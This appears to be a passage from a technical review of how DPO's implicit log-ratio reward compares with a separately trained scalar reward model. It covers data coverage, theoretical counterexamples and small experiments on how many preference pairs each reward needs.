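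Limited preference pairs can, in principle, hurt the log-ratio reward more. In Razin and colleagues' theorem about unseen tokens, the test words are absent from the training data for both rewards, but only the scalar head can learn to rank them. Adding pairs that used those words would let the log-ratio learn to rank them too. Narrow data may therefore hurt the log-ratio more because it depends on particular tokens and needs its training pairs to cover more wordings.

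There is little evidence on how much this matters with real preference data. Most research on coverage compares the policies that DPO and RLHF produce, not the accuracy of the two rewards. Only one experiment, on a small model, seems to compare both rewards at several dataset sizes.

### What coverage means

Coverage is how far the training pairs represent the responses on which the reward will later be used. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a precise definition for the case where the training responses come from the reference model. Global coverage holds if there is a constant C such that

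π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

for every policy, prompt and response. In other words, no policy may write any response more than C times as often as the reference model does. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference.

A language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so a finite C usually exists, but it can be too large to be useful. If the reference model generates a response with probability e⁻²⁰⁰, C must be at least e²⁰⁰ for a policy that always generates that response.

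This definition of coverage also ignores meaning. A paraphrase of a common response can be extremely improbable under the reference model, yet a scalar head may score it easily because the paraphrase's hidden representation is similar to those in the training data. Coverage is therefore only loosely related to how hard a response is to rank.

### Fitting the pairs without constraining other responses

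Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, showed with three responses how DPO can fit its data perfectly and still produce a bad policy. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that RLHF most often uses. The only training pair prefers response 1 to response 2:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
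| A possible DPO policy | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives the first two responses probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This is zero whenever b is zero, even if a is small, so most of the probability can go to response 3. PPO can't do this, because the KL penalty is infinite for a policy that produces a response the reference model never produces. Xu and colleagues also proved that the policies RLHF can reach from a given dataset are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss.

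A scalar head trained on this pair has to score response 1 above response 2, but like the log-ratio reward, it can give response 3 any score. The counterexample is about policies, and it gives no reason to expect the scalar head to rank response 3 more accurately.

Xu and colleagues found the same thing in a small experiment with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23, and the separately trained reward model also overvalued such responses. PPO still found the best policy because the KL penalty limited the damage from the reward model's errors. PPO also consistently beat DPO in their larger experiments on dialogue and code, but those experiments also measured policy quality.

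### Accurate rewards can still give a bad policy

Song and colleagues pointed out that earlier counterexamples allowed the learned reward to be arbitrarily wrong. They proved that DPO can fail even when its log-ratio is almost exactly right on average for responses sampled from the reference model.

Their construction also has a third response with zero probability under the reference model. Suppose β = 0.1 and the log-ratio reward is 0.01 too low for each of the other two responses. Their probabilities are then about 90% of what they should be, and the remaining probability, about 10%, goes to the third response. This makes the KL divergence infinite, so the policy's score under the RLHF objective is minus infinity. But the log-ratio reward still ranks the other two responses correctly because their errors are equal.

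When coverage holds, both methods have similar guarantees. If ε is the mean squared error of the reward on the reference model's responses, the policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times C√ε. C comes from global coverage for DPO and from local coverage for RLHF, and the local C is never larger. RLHF can use the local C because it applies the KL penalty to the policy's own responses and because Song and colleagues assume its reward model's scores are bounded.

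Both guarantees take the reward's accuracy on familiar responses as given. They describe what happens to a policy after the reward is learned, so they can't explain why one reward ranks unfamiliar responses less accurately.

Song and colleagues used the analysis to design HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to DPO. The penalty is computed on responses that the model writes during training, which need no labels. On Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. A HyPO model still has a log-ratio reward, so testing that reward on unfamiliar pairs would show whether the penalty improves how the model ranks responses as well as how it writes them.

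### Better at classifying pairs, worse at writing

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper, tested whether data coverage explains why online methods produced better policies than offline ones. Online methods train on responses that the model writes during training, while offline methods such as DPO use a fixed dataset. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain the difference on its own.

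The offline policies were better than the online ones at classifying which response in a pair was preferred, but worse at writing responses. The comparison didn't include a scalar head, so it doesn't measure the ranking gap. But it is further evidence that we can't infer how well DPO ranks responses from how well it writes them.

### The 2026 condition for DPO and RLHF to agree

A more recent result depends on the reference model instead of the range of the data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only if every training pair satisfies

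log[π_ref(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] > −[r*(x, y⁺) − r*(x, y⁻)] / β

where r* is the true reward. The reference model may favour the rejected response, but not so strongly that the reward difference fails to outweigh it.

The pair from the first section, where the reference model favours the rejected response five to one and 60% of raters prefer the chosen one, meets this condition at β = 0.1. It doesn't at β = 0.5, because the left-hand side is −1.6, which is less than the right-hand side of −0.8. The best policy under the RLHF objective would then generate the rejected response more than twice as often as the chosen one.

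With unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model and a policy that can represent any distribution, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum whether or not the condition holds. The condition determines whether that optimum gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives when the condition fails, which seems too strong.

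It makes no difference to the ideal ranking. In the example with β = 0.5, the best policy's log-ratio is still 0.41 higher for the chosen response, so it ranks the pair correctly. The experiments also measure policies. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' method had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO.

### Shared features can make up for missing pairs

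A reward can rank a response missing from the data if that response shares features with responses in the data. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). A response's raw score is the inner product of its features with a weight vector. The weight vector starts at (1, 1), so all three responses begin with the same score and a probability of one third each.

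Suppose the data compare only the first two responses and the second one wins. Training shifts weight from the first feature to the second. If the weights reach (0, 2), the three responses have probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. The third response gains the most, though it never appears in the data. If it is the best response, DPO has generalized correctly, even though the chosen response has become less probable.

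A scalar head on the same features would learn the same order as the log-ratio reward. Shi and colleagues note more generally that if the reward and the policy are both linear in the same features of a whole response, they have the same ideal weights and need the same number of samples. So if the log-ratio reward needs more data, the reason must be either that a language model builds its probabilities token by token or that the two rewards can use different features.

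Shared features can also cause errors. In the example from Gopalan and colleagues, a single parameter θ controls the probabilities of all three responses. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third, so the example satisfies global coverage with C = 3. DPO can still fail, depending on how often each pair occurs.

The true order is response 2, then 1, then 3. The log-ratio rewards are proportional to θ, −θ and 0, so they can produce only two orders:

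| Sign of θ | Order of the log-ratio rewards | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1, 3, 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Negative | 2, 3, 1 | 2 of 3 |

If all three comparisons are equally common, minimizing the DPO loss makes θ negative. If responses 1 and 3 are compared more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs, θ becomes positive and ranking accuracy falls from 67% to 33%, even though the data still includes all three pairs.

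This does concern ranking, but a scalar head would behave the same way if its only feature took the values 1, −1 and 0.

Gopalan and colleagues also report how well modified DPO models order unfamiliar pairs. Their method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the reward of each training response, so that the network doesn't have to account for every preference by itself. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes in the reward that would leave the RLHF policy approximately the same. After training on UltraFeedback, accuracy changed from that of the starting model by the following percentages:

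| Starting model | RewardBench 2: DPO | RewardBench 2: AuxDPO | MMLU-Pro: DPO | MMLU-Pro: AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +14.3 | +32.4 | +8.2 | +14.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +14.1 | +43.3 | +6.3 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −8.2 | +18.4 | +11.3 | +22.2 |

RewardBench 2 is a newer version of RewardBench, and MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice questions that the researchers turned into pairs. AuxDPO beat ordinary DPO every time with the same preference data, so ordinary DPO doesn't use all the information in the pairs. But the test compares the trained model's scores for the two responses without subtracting the reference model's, and it includes no scalar head, so it can't show how much of the ranking gap AuxDPO would close.

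### A task where the log-ratio provably needs more pairs

Shi and colleagues built a task to show that DPO can need far more data. Each response has two tokens, a and b, and d features describe each position. The part of the reward that a model has to learn for the first token depends on only k of the d features, where k is much smaller than d.

The second token's score has one part that depends on b and another that depends only on a. A reward model learns both parts from the second token's features. The policy can't learn the part that depends only on a from those features, because that part is the same for every b and cancels in the softmax. It has to learn that part at the first token instead, where the part can involve all d features.

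With n training pairs, and leaving out constants, the mean squared error in the reward differences is at most about k log(d)/n for the separate reward and at least about d/n for the log-ratio. The proof relies on several special assumptions:

- Both models already know the correct weights for the second token.
- Every training response repeats one token, so that b is the same as a.
- The reference model's predictions for the second token don't depend on the first.
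- The separate reward's training procedure looks specifically for a solution that uses at most k features.
- The lower bound for the log-ratio applies only when n is at least about d² log(d).

The last two assumptions limit the result the most. Ordinary reward-model training doesn't search for a solution with k features, and an exact search takes a lot of computation. Shi and colleagues also analyse a faster method, with an error of at most about √(k log(d)/n). But once n is large enough for the lower bound to apply, this guarantee is weaker than the one for DPO, so the proven advantage applies only to the exact search. With 1,000 features, the lower bound also requires roughly 7 million pairs, by which point both errors are tiny.

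It is plausible that only a few features matter. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. If 5% of 1,000 features matter, the formulas imply that the separate reward needs about a third as many pairs as DPO, again ignoring constants.

The policy in this construction also differs from the one Razin and colleagues analysed, which has a separate row of the unembedding matrix for each token, so the two results identify different possible disadvantages of the log-ratio reward. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is specific and that the theorem doesn't directly extend to responses of three or more tokens. They measure error on the training pairs and then derive a result about policy quality, so the theorem doesn't give ranking accuracy on unfamiliar responses.

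### Changing the number of pairs

Shi and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the test we need. They trained both rewards from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for which response is better and which is safer. They used three random seeds and 2,000 evaluation pairs for each type of label. As the number of training pairs fell, the scalar head outperformed the log-ratio on both types of label.

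This is the most direct evidence that limited data hurt the log-ratio more, and it fits the large gap that Razin and colleagues found on familiar chat after training on only 2,000 pairs. But Shi and colleagues used nearly the same settings for both rewards and did little tuning. Lin and colleagues found that the log-ratio worked best with a lower learning rate than the scalar head, so shared settings may have put it at a disadvantage. Both rewards reached at least 85% accuracy on their training pairs, so neither failed to learn completely, but the settings could still have been poorly chosen.

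The evaluation pairs also came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so the experiment measures how well the two rewards learn from few pairs when tested on similar data, not how they handle new wording or subjects. Removing pairs at random reduces both the amount and the variety of the data, so we can't tell which one matters.

To separate the effects of quantity and variety, researchers could draw training sets of equal size from one large collection. A narrow set might contain one model's responses to a few kinds of request, and a broad set many models' responses to many kinds. The sets should match in average length and label reliability. Researchers would need to tune both rewards separately on each set and test them on the same few thousand unfamiliar pairs. Repeating this at several sizes would show the effect of quantity.

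More varied data should make both rewards more accurate, so the test is whether the accuracy gap between them changes. If the log-ratio reward does worse because its training pairs cover too few wordings, the gap on paraphrases should shrink when the training set becomes more varied but no larger. If it just needs more examples, the gap should shrink as the number of pairs grows, even when their variety stays the same.

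Researchers could start with less compute by using models already trained on matched data. They could sort the test pairs by how many of their short phrases also occur in the training responses, and check whether the scalar head's lead grows as that overlap falls.
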